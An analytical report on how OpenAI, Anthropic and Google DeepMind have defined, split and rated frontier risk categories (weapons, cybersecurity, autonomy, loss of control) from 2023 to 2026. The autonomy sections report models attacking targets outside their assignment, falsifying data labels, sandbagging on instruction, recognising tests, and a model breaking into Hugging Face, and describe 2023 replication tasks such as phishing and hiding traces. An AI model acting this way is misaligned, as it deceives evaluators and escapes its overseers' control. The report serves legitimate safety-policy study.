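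Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* described the April 2026 version as an improvement that still relied on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. The same criticism applies to how all three companies choose their categories. Google DeepMind says it consults its internal risk taxonomies, its own experts and outside research, but its framework has no list of criteria like OpenAI's. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm, which resembles the tripwire method.

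Anthropic promises to give its criteria in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. The threshold for automated research in its policy could apply to energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but Anthropic tests only AI research for now, partly, it says, because that field is easier to assess.

### Google's tracked capability levels

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower tier to existing risk categories to cover less extreme harms. Its framework already had critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The new tracked capability levels mark a heightened risk of harm that is significant but not severe. OpenAI uses "Tracked" differently, for the group of risks it watches more closely. Google gives no number of deaths or amount of damage for either "significant" or "severe".

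Google has defined two tracked levels so far. A model reaches the CBRN level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm. It reaches the stealth and situational awareness level if it can discover enough about its surroundings and get around basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. Google may add tracked levels, but cyberattacks and manipulation still have only critical levels.

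A model at either a tracked or a critical level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. At a critical level, Google also requires a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced severe risk to an acceptable level, which colleagues or outsiders could examine. It also recommends a specific security standard for the model's weights, the numerical values a thief would need to run a copy. At a tracked level, Google needs no safety case and has more freedom in choosing security measures.

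A year earlier, OpenAI had done the opposite, dropping the "low" and "medium" ratings from its framework because they had played no part in its decisions. Google's lower tier has consequences, so Google could use it to catch some dangers before they become extreme. But the tier does not extend the framework to new kinds of harm. Google has no tracked level for economic disruption, bias or loss of privacy, however widespread they become.

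### Lists set by law

European and Californian law now gives developers a second list of risks to consider. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union, so some overlap between the legal and company lists is to be expected.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU AI Act, names four systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. METR's (2025) template for company frameworks, which is based mainly on the Code, defines systemic risk as any foreseeable risk of large-scale harm to health and safety, security, basic rights or society as a whole. Widespread discrimination could fit that definition but is not one of the four named risks.

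California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI used both this law and the European rules in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which uses "systemic risk" to cover California's "catastrophic risk" as well as the European term. The framework's loss of control category includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

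Developers have used "catastrophic", "severe" and "systemic" for very different amounts of harm. Anthropic has changed its definition since the first version of its policy (Anthropic, 2023).

| Source and date | Term | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it |
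| OpenAI, December 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm to or death of many people |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Severe and significant harm | No figures; significant harm is the lower level |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Systemic risk | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in one incident |
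| Anthropic, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | The most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems |

An incident that killed 60 people would exceed the threshold in OpenAI's 2026 legal framework but fall far below the one in its 2025 Preparedness Framework. The lower threshold does not cover every harm that the older framework excludes. A loss of $200 each for a billion people could be severe under the 2025 definition, but it would meet the 2026 threshold only if it came from a single incident and counted as a property loss.

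OpenAI uses both the Preparedness Framework and the newer Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. It added that this framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. The same danger can therefore be classified differently in the two frameworks. For example, AI self-improvement is its own category in the Preparedness Framework but only one source of loss of control in the Frontier Governance Framework.

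When a law lists a risk, a company may also restore that category to its framework without setting a test for it. OpenAI set three risk tiers each for cyber offense, CBRN and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, for which it calls its approach exploratory. METR (2025) gave a related warning about its own template, saying that it does not believe the text reduces risks to acceptable levels and would not recommend using it if regulation did not require such documents.

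Anthropic separated its legal duties from its voluntary policy. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions in other documents. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* names one of these documents, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as part of its response to the laws of California and New York and the EU's Code. The four thresholds in the voluntary policy are therefore not a complete list of the risks Anthropic has to manage.

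Google has kept one framework that discusses neither law, although its four current categories closely resemble the EU's four. Flynn and colleagues linked the addition of manipulation in September 2025 to Google's own research on how AI systems manipulate people. The April 2026 framework also has a "risk acceptance determination", a term that OpenAI uses in the document it wrote for regulators. The shared vocabulary suggests that the Code influenced Google's text, but Google attributes its changes to research, experience and evolving industry practice.

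## Weapons and cybersecurity: lasting names, changing scope

Weapons and cybersecurity have lasted better than any other headings in the GPT-4 card. Each has a close counterpart in every framework OpenAI has published since, and Anthropic and Google have tested models for both. Their results are still hard to treat as a continuous record of how dangerous models have become, because OpenAI has changed the scope of both categories and the abilities that count as High or Critical, and Anthropic and Google have defined the categories in their own ways and at different times.

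### Weapons at OpenAI

The GPT-4 heading "Proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons" was broader than OpenAI's testing, since a footnote set conventional weapons aside. Nine months later, OpenAI dropped them from the category name too when it adopted CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) in its first Preparedness Framework. This was probably because the framework covered only catastrophic risks, and a model that helps someone obtain a conventional weapon such as a rifle will seldom cause a catastrophe.

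OpenAI reported evidence about ordinary violence under headings other than weapons. The 2023 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* discussed the weapons tests alongside the finding that GPT-4 could produce "content useful for planning attacks or violence", but OpenAI had listed that finding under "Harmful content". In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI likewise treats requests for help with violent attacks as a question of safe responses, separate from its tests for severe harm.

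OpenAI's 2023 weapons tests mainly measured how much easier the model made it to get information. OpenAI concluded that the key danger was quick access to public but hard-to-find information, in a form that a non-expert could understand. It expected the answers to be most useful to people without formal scientific training. A weapon-maker would also need controlled materials and laboratory equipment. The red team did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model this way.

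In December 2023 OpenAI replaced this open-ended comparison with four risk levels. It rewrote the levels in April 2025, when it renamed the category "Biological and Chemical".

| Level | CBRN, December 2023 | Biological and Chemical, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model is about as useful as textbooks and search engines | No such level |
| Medium | It gives experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | No such level |
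| High | It enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or anyone with basic training to create a CBRN threat | It enables a novice with a basic technical background to create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Critical | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or anyone at all to create a known CBRN threat, or it can produce a CBRN threat without human intervention when connected to equipment | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or it can produce a biological threat without human intervention when connected to equipment |

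The High condition about novices with basic training changed little between 2023 and 2025, but the conditions about experts changed more. In 2023 a model could reach High by helping an expert develop a novel threat, even a weak one, because OpenAI saw this as an early sign of catastrophic threats to come. In 2025 OpenAI kept only the condition about highly dangerous novel threats, which belongs to the Critical level. A model that helped experts develop weak novel threats but didn't help novices would therefore have been High under the 2023 version and below High under the 2025 version.

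Coverage of chemical weapons also narrowed, although the category's name still includes them. The Critical condition about production without human intervention now mentions only biological threats.

OpenAI's ratings relied heavily on biology even under the CBRN heading. The company rated GPT-4o Low, but gave a Medium rating to o1-preview, a reasoning model released in September 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* reported that o1-preview received the higher rating because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* objected that this did not show whether the model could also help a novice. The objection was fair, because a model that could help novices would have been rated High.

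OpenAI's later ratings were less informative because it dropped the Medium level. The *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, gives that model a Medium rating for CBRN. Three months later, the *o3 and o4-mini system card* reported that the newer models did not reach High in the renamed category. Readers can't tell from these two results whether o3 was far more capable than o3-mini or no more capable at all.

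OpenAI sometimes rates a model High as a precaution, without having shown that it is dangerous. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It gave GPT-6 Astra the same precautionary rating in September 2026. Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative scores on three of the four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting that the company used for the High threshold.

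One of those three results depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. On 60 questions about hands-on knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% mark. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The adjustment is reasonable because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions can otherwise look less able than it is, but the 90% is only an upper bound on what the model knows.

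OpenAI also changed its tests for the Critical threshold while assessing Astra, retiring two and adding three. Astra stayed below the provisional marks on all four tests in the new set. By reading transcripts, OpenAI found a flaw in one of the retired tests. Some interim versions of the model had used a label in the test environment to work out how many answers were correct. None of the High or Critical tests covered chemical weapons.

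### The demotion of nuclear and radiological risk

OpenAI began to separate nuclear and radiological risk from the rest of CBRN before it changed its framework. The December 2024 system card for o1 gave "Chemical and Biological Threat Creation" its own section and a Medium rating, and covered radiological and nuclear threats separately. For the latter, nine specialists with experience in industry and government questioned a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse. OpenAI had chosen them for that experience and trained them on the framework's four CBRN levels. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security researcher at MIT, wrote the questions for two further knowledge tests, and OpenAI reported that o1 scored 70% on one of them.

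Four months later OpenAI made nuclear and radiological threats a Research Category. It had evidently been able to run some tests, but they did not follow the potential for harm closely enough for a Tracked Category. OpenAI argued that basic information about nuclear weapons design is public, but that building a working weapon takes considerable classified expertise. A builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. Unclassified tests can show what a model has learned from open sources, but they cannot fully show how much closer that knowledge would bring someone to a weapon.

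This reasoning fits nuclear weapons better than radiological ones. A device that spreads radioactive material does not need fissile material or a warhead design, so the physical barriers and secrecy protect less against it. OpenAI wrote that its nuclear work also informs its work on radiological weapons, and that it would prioritize nuclear research because the harm was likely to be much more severe. That is a good reason to study nuclear risk first, but it does not explain why radiological risk should have no threshold.

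The demotion means OpenAI no longer has to measure nuclear and radiological abilities at each covered release, and no level of ability in this area automatically requires it to hold back a model. OpenAI still trains models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and tests whether they do, but these tests don't measure what a model could do for someone who got past its safety training. The company also promised to develop its threat models and to consult US national security officials about how to assess the risks.

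In May 2026 OpenAI brought back the CBRN heading in its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote for regulators. The new description covers accidents as well as attacks, and acquiring and releasing weapons as well as designing them. However, OpenAI repeated its explanation about classified nuclear information almost word for word and set no nuclear or radiological threshold. Four months later, its capability assessment of Astra had no section on nuclear or radiological risk.

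### Weapons at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google began with biological risks alone. Anthropic widened its framework heading to CBRN in October 2024, and Google had done the same by September 2025.

Anthropic handled the four parts of CBRN differently. For its May 2025 system card on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, it ran its own biological tests but none specific to chemical weapons. It left nuclear and radiological tests to the US National Nuclear Security Administration and did not publish the results. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the CBRN threshold, so it released the model under ASL-3, a stricter standard than Sonnet 4's. Outsiders could check only the biological evidence for that decision.

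In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed its thresholds to chemical and biological weapons, ten months after OpenAI took a similar step. Anthropic now separates novel weapons from known ones, much as OpenAI separates Critical from High. Google has kept chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in its framework heading. It described questions on all four in the longer edition of its first Gemini report. Specialists judged the biological, radiological and nuclear answers, and Google scored the chemical ones automatically.

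| Developer | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear and radiological |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Thresholds and published tests | Thresholds, with biological tests as the indicator | Named in the legal framework, but no thresholds |
| Anthropic, 2025 to 2026 | Thresholds and published tests | Thresholds, but no specific tests in the May 2025 card | Part of the CBRN threshold until February 2026; government tests with unpublished results |
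| Google DeepMind, 2024 to 2026 | CBRN thresholds; tests in the longer Gemini report | The same | The same |

CBRN ratings from different companies are therefore not equivalent. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold for CBRN, which Google sets below the critical level. Anthropic's ASL-3 decision on Opus 4 used a different scale. Both companies took extra precautions, but neither result shows which model knew more about weapons.

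### Cybersecurity at OpenAI

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was weak at building exploits and did not improve on existing tools for scouting a target, exploiting its flaws or moving through a network. It was worse than those tools at finding new vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributed these results to the model's false statements and limited context window, but thought GPT-4 might speed up some steps of an attack, such as summarising stolen data.

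These findings would probably have meant a Low rating on the scale OpenAI introduced that December. To be rated Medium, a model had to make attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by saving them more than half their time. In 2025, OpenAI kept only the two levels above Medium and reworded them.

| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model develops "high-value exploits against hardened targets" without human intervention, or carries out whole operations of this kind when given "a detailed strategy" | The model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
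| Critical | It develops working exploits for unknown flaws "across all software projects", or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | It develops such exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or meets the same condition on novel attacks |

In 2023 OpenAI based its High cybersecurity threshold on scarcity. It explained that the most valuable exploits are rare, whereas attackers can already buy weaker ones cheaply, so access to those does not limit them. In 2025 it put more weight on volume, because a model that automates and multiplies familiar attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Most models that met the old threshold would probably meet the new one, but a model can now also qualify through abilities OpenAI once considered too common to matter.

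OpenAI lowered the threshold for Critical without fully updating its reasoning. Its 2025 explanation still refers to exploits "for all software", although OpenAI changed its 2023 warning that these "would" lead to catastrophe to "could".

OpenAI also linked the category to the danger that a model with strong hacking skills might break out of its restricted environment or disable the monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to track. At the High level, OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. AI Lab Watch pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered this requirement and was moderately worried about where OpenAI had set the thresholds, "especially for cyber". If the cybersecurity threshold is too high, protections against misaligned models will also arrive late.

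OpenAI changed its release rules at the same time. The 2023 framework barred it from releasing a model that still scored High after safeguards were added. Since 2025 the ratings have described what a model can do without effective refusals, and OpenAI may release a High model once it judges the safeguards sufficient. A High model on the market in 2026 is therefore not evidence that OpenAI broke the 2023 rule. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as the ability to open unprecedented ones.

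o3-mini was still Low for cybersecurity in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. It later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, at the same level.

### The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI decided on August 7, 2026 that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). After more tests, it confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model two days later.

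The strongest evidence came from a test in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. The model took 29 hours to build a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Irregular, the outside security lab, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, but none of the seven hardest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

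Benchmark scores were less conclusive. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in its training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI then built a newer version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than Sol.

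OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) bases the rating on Astra's ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without guidance. This is the condition OpenAI relaxed in 2025. The overview does not base the rating on the condition on novel attacks, which OpenAI had left unchanged. The new wording therefore probably helped Astra get a Critical rating, or at least made the decision easier.

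Whether Astra meets even the relaxed condition depends on what "many" and "hardened" mean, and OpenAI has defined neither with a number. Irregular's results leave room for doubt, because none of the targets Astra broke into was fully hardened. OpenAI was right to choose the higher rating despite this doubt, given how much damage an underestimate could do.

The rating also exposed an unfinished part of the framework. In April 2025 OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, and AI Lab Watch had noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to that level. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after the provisional finding about Astra, OpenAI announced it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the decision to Astra and to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,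 by another unreleased OpenAI model. The Astra card still uses the April 2025 thresholds.

Those rules required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, it stopped some work and continued the rest under stricter controls. It paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. At release, it limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

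### Cybersecurity at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the same test results could not have had a formal consequence there. The company still reported cyber tests in the Claude Opus 4 card. It could respond to a worrying result, but its policy did not require a response to any particular result.

Google has had formal cyber thresholds since May 2024, five months after OpenAI. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the early-warning mark for cyber abilities but not the critical level. This gives readers a little more information than OpenAI's "below High", because it shows that a model is approaching the threshold.

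### The ratings in sequence

Only OpenAI has published ratings for both categories over most of the period. The table combines the results from its cards.

| Model | Weapons | Cybersecurity | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | No rating | No rating | None |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Low | Low | Four levels |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Medium | Low | Four levels |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Medium | Low | Four levels |
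| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Below High | Below High | Two thresholds |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, as a precaution | Below High | Two thresholds |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | High, as a precaution | Critical | Two thresholds |

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings rose from Low to Critical in 20 months. The increase is credible because GPT-4 could seldom build an exploit for a flaw that someone had already found, while Astra found flaws by itself and used them to break into a current browser. That difference is too large for changes in wording to explain. But the ratings do not show how quickly the ability grew, because OpenAI moved the thresholds and replaced the tests during that time.

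The evidence of growth is weaker for weapons. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent and Astra the same rating more than a year apart, both times because it could not rule out that level of capability.

A category's name and what it measured did not always change together. OpenAI kept the name "Cybersecurity" from the GPT-4 card to the Astra card but rewrote both thresholds. It changed the weapons heading three times, but one condition, that a model enables someone with only basic training to create a known biological or chemical threat, has changed little since December 2023.

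## Autonomy: one category divided into several

OpenAI has kept weapons and cybersecurity as recognisable categories since 2023, but it has regrouped the risks of a model acting on its own in each new framework. The GPT-4 card put these risks under one heading, "Potential for risky emergent behaviors", and by April 2025 OpenAI had split them into five categories. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also began with a category for replication or autonomy, and each now sorts these risks differently.

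### The 2023 replication test

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI discussed abilities that may appear as models become more powerful. It was most concerned about long-term planning, the pursuit of power and resources, and "agentic" behaviour, such as pursuing goals that nobody specified and did not come up in training. Outsiders tested only a small part of these abilities. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, studied whether GPT-4 could replicate and gather resources by itself.

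The centre considered a model running on a cloud server with a little money and paid access to a language model. Could it earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust? To find out, the researchers broke the problem into smaller tasks. The five that OpenAI named were:

- carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person
- setting up an open-source language model on a new server
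- making sensible plans that took account of weak points in its own situation
- hiding its traces on the server it was using
- getting people to do simple jobs through services such as TaskRabbit

GPT-4 persuaded the TaskRabbit worker, but OpenAI concluded that it was "probably not yet capable" of doing the whole job autonomously. The centre tested earlier versions of the model, so the result is weaker evidence about the version OpenAI released. That version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier ones.

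*Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks* (an LMA is a language model agent) explains why the centre's researchers used tasks like these. Most benchmarks are short, self-contained problems such as multiple-choice questions, but the danger depends on how a system behaves in real environments. The researchers built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, so the early work on replication covered models from two of the three developers.

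### Model autonomy in December 2023

OpenAI created the Model autonomy category by combining replication, adaptation and AI research. It was worried about human attackers as well as the model itself, because a model's autonomy would let attackers run large-scale misuse that adapts to changing conditions and evades attempts to stop it. The table separates the two kinds of ability that OpenAI combined in the category's levels.

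| Level | Acting independently | Coding and AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model takes single actions when told to | No condition |
| Medium | It completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, for example by finishing a paid freelance task | It completes well-specified coding tasks in a small or practice codebase |
| High | No condition | It completes open-ended, novel machine learning tasks in a production codebase that are a significant step towards self-improvement |
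| Critical | It survives and replicates with minimal instructions, or copies itself out past OpenAI's current security | It conducts AI research fully autonomously |

The category had no High condition for replication, so a model that grew steadily better at surviving on its own could have gone from Medium, which allowed release, straight to Critical, which also ruled out further development. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi thought the High threshold for autonomy seemed too high, and the missing condition is one reason to agree.

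A single rating also did not show which ability had improved. A model could be rated Critical for being able to copy itself past OpenAI's security, and OpenAI feared that such a model might be very hard to control or shut down. A model could also be rated Critical for being able to find and confirm a way of doubling the efficiency of AI computing. OpenAI feared that this could start an "intelligence explosion", in which a system improves itself, becomes better at making further improvements and soon advances too fast for people to react.

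This did not matter for GPT-4o in 2024, because its Low rating ruled out both. The GPT-4o system card also included outside assessments of the model's general autonomous capabilities.

### The split in April 2025

OpenAI divided Model autonomy into one Tracked Category, AI Self-improvement, and two Research Categories, long-range autonomy and replication. It separated self-improvement partly because a rapid acceleration in AI abilities would be hard to track and could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. The tests for self-improvement also differed from those for the other two. OpenAI considered the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication too immature for a Tracked Category, but said that both could become Tracked Categories later.

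It added two more Research Categories, Sandbagging and Undermining Safeguards, for models that distort safety tests or work against controls.

| Heading | What it covers | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Self-improvement (Tracked) | Speeding up AI research, including research that improves the model itself | At High, apply strict security controls; at Critical, halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
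| Long-range Autonomy (Research) | Carrying out a long series of actions that could cause severe harm, without human direction | If the model is also High or Critical in a Tracked Category, report on safeguards against misalignment |
| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation (Research) | Surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown, gathering resources and committing crimes that together cause severe harm, without using abilities from Tracked Categories | Make this a Tracked Category |
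| Sandbagging (Research) | Performing very differently in safety tests than in real use | Use test methods that overcome this, or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability |
| Undermining Safeguards (Research) | Acting against safeguards, for example through deception or sabotage | If the model is also High or Critical in a Tracked Category, show that the safeguards would withstand this |

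OpenAI calls its responses for Research Categories "potential", so it commits to them less firmly than to its responses for self-improvement. The response for replication offers the least protection because OpenAI would only promote the category. It would still have to write thresholds and decide what to do when a model reached them.

The new framework does not place the old condition about a model copying itself past OpenAI's security under any one heading. Such a model would probably have to hack its way out, and OpenAI discusses models that bypass its restrictions and monitoring under Cybersecurity. The replication category also excludes replication that relies on tracked abilities. It therefore mostly covers what a model could do without advanced hacking, such as earning money, renting servers and persuading people to help. The Alignment Research Center had tested much the same abilities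 in 2023.

None of the centre's five tasks would now count towards AI Self-improvement. Setting up a language model on a new server and using TaskRabbit fit best under replication. Planning and phishing fit under Long-range Autonomy, which includes social engineering, and hiding traces is closest to Undermining Safeguards. If someone repeated the 2023 exercise today, most of the findings would fall into categories for which OpenAI has set no threshold.

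OpenAI also raised the Critical threshold for AI research, the part of the category it kept. In 2023, its example of fully autonomous research was a model that found and confirmed a single doubling of efficiency. The 2025 threshold requires either a superhuman research agent or a sustained fivefold speed-up in AI progress, so a model could match the 2023 example and still fall well short of the new threshold.

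AI Lab Watch welcomed the Research Categories and was not worried about self-improvement in models below the High threshold. But it pointed out that reaching High led only to stronger security, and tentatively wished that internal use of such a model would also require safeguards against misalignment. That wish is reasonable, because a developer would probably use a model good at AI research to build its successors. AI Lab Watch was also unsure whether or when OpenAI would measure the Research Categories, and noted that the company's promise to publish test results mentions only Tracked Categories.

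### Loss of control in May 2026

OpenAI recombined much of this material under "Loss of control" in its Frontier Governance Framework. The category covers cases in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI lists misalignment, deception and self-improvement among the possible causes. The regrouping is partial because OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework, which keeps the separate headings.

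The new category has three tiers, and each combines general competence with an ability to escape oversight.

| Tier | Competence | Escaping oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks, but below the level of human experts | Deceives only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably avoids detection across several kinds of evaluation |
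| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control |

OpenAI does not explain how it would classify a model that works as well as an expert but is poor at deception. Such a model might belong in Tier 2 for competence and Tier 1 for stealth. Replication does not appear by name. The closest match is a Tier 3 example, a model that acquires resources and expands its capacity despite active countermeasures.

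OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, so the parts it demoted in 2025 are still provisional. But the new framework restores a link to release decisions. OpenAI says it estimates the likelihood and severity of loss of control, and does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The framework can also apply to models used only inside the company, if the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

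| Ability | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Model autonomy, High and Critical | AI Self-improvement | A cause of Loss of control |
| Replication | Model autonomy, Critical | Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Not named; resource acquisition is an example in Tier 3 |
| Copying itself past security | Model autonomy, Critical | No heading; related risks under Cybersecurity | Evading a developer's controls, under Loss of control |
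| Long series of actions | Model autonomy, Medium | Long-range Autonomy | All three tiers of Loss of control |
| Deception | Persuasion | Sandbagging; Undermining Safeguards | All three tiers of Loss of control |

### The evidence in the GPT-6 Astra card

The OpenAI card for GPT-6 Astra, published four months later, follows the Preparedness Framework and has no section called "Loss of control". OpenAI placed the model below High for AI self-improvement based on five kinds of test, which it had introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had to fix bugs in research experiments, write efficient code for OpenAI's hardware, speed up the training of a small language model, improve existing open-source models, and solve problems from machine learning competitions. OpenAI had stopped using two older tests because scores on one were approaching the maximum and some problems in the other turned out to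 be impossible under test conditions.

These tests are closer to real research than the ones they replaced, but still small. In the training exercise, the model works with a single graphics processor. OpenAI warned that success in this exercise does not show that the model can design and run the training of a leading model.

The tests also don't show whether Astra would have been rated High in 2023. OpenAI's example of a High task then was a change to its own code that trained a new model to be better at editing code. One current test is similar because it includes improving a model's score on a coding benchmark, but it uses small open-source models and runs outside OpenAI's production code.

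The card's capability assessment has no section on replication or long-range autonomy. But OpenAI evidently considered Astra's autonomy, because it said its framework required safeguards for internal use due to the model's ability to act autonomously together with its cyber abilities. OpenAI had listed a similar response for Long-range Autonomy. A Research Category can therefore affect a decision, but outsiders have no published threshold to check the judgement against.

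OpenAI reported its evidence on deception and resistance to oversight under "Alignment" and "Monitorability", separately from the Preparedness results. In one test, OpenAI simulated how Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have continued 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misaligned behaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises and saw it attack targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

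Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested for strategic deception and sabotage. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo also had only three days for its evaluation, and did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

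OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when instructed to. This does not show that Astra would do so without instruction, but it matters for the self-improvement rating, because a low score is weaker evidence if a model can hide its abilities. Readers of only the card's Preparedness section will miss this connection between a Research Category and a Tracked one.

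### Anthropic: from replication to AI research

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the main threshold for autonomous replication in its Responsible Scaling Policy with one for autonomous AI research. The new threshold can partly substitute for the old one, because a model that can do a researcher's job could probably also manage copies of itself on rented servers. But the research threshold would give late warning of a model that learned to replicate before it was any good at research.

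In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic also began to report an alignment assessment separately from the tests for its policy. In February 2026, it added a threshold to the policy itself for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings.

In November 2026, two months after OpenAI placed Astra below High, Anthropic decided that it had met its research threshold. This does not prove that Anthropic's models were better at research, because the companies define their thresholds differently and Anthropic relied on a forecast, while OpenAI relied on tests of a finished model.

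### Google DeepMind: from autonomy to misalignment

Google DeepMind never combined AI research with replication as OpenAI did. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, already had separate domains for autonomy and machine learning R&D, according to AGORA. AGORA's summary of version 2.0, from February 2025, does not mention autonomy and describes a framework built around misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Flynn and colleagues described the thresholds for deceptive alignment as exploratory warning levels for "instrumental reasoning". These levels would show when a model starts to think deceptively.

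In September 2025 Google DeepMind listed misuse, machine learning R&D and misalignment as three kinds of risk, but it had begun to connect the last two. Flynn and colleagues argued that a model able to speed up AI research could do harm through its own undirected actions as well as through misuse, particularly because developers were likely to use it to build other AI systems. Google therefore extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its advanced research thresholds. Flynn and colleagues were concerned about models that interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. OpenAI later defined loss of control in almost the same way.

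Google DeepMind merged the two domains in April 2026, a change that Frontier Risk also noted in its review. Google's reasoning was that strong research abilities could increase several dangers at once, including misalignment and misuse. It kept separate thresholds within the merged domain:

- **Stealth and situational awareness (tracked level):** Google assesses the remaining misalignment risk periodically, including the risk from sensitive internal uses, and adds safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable.
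- **Research acceleration (critical level):** Google has used the model to speed up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past.
- **Research automation (critical level):** The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

Google recommends its strictest security level for models that can automate research, because a thief with enough computing power could use one to develop far more powerful models. None of the three thresholds mentions replication, but Google says its security measures also protect against a model copying its own weights elsewhere.

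### Splitting without demoting

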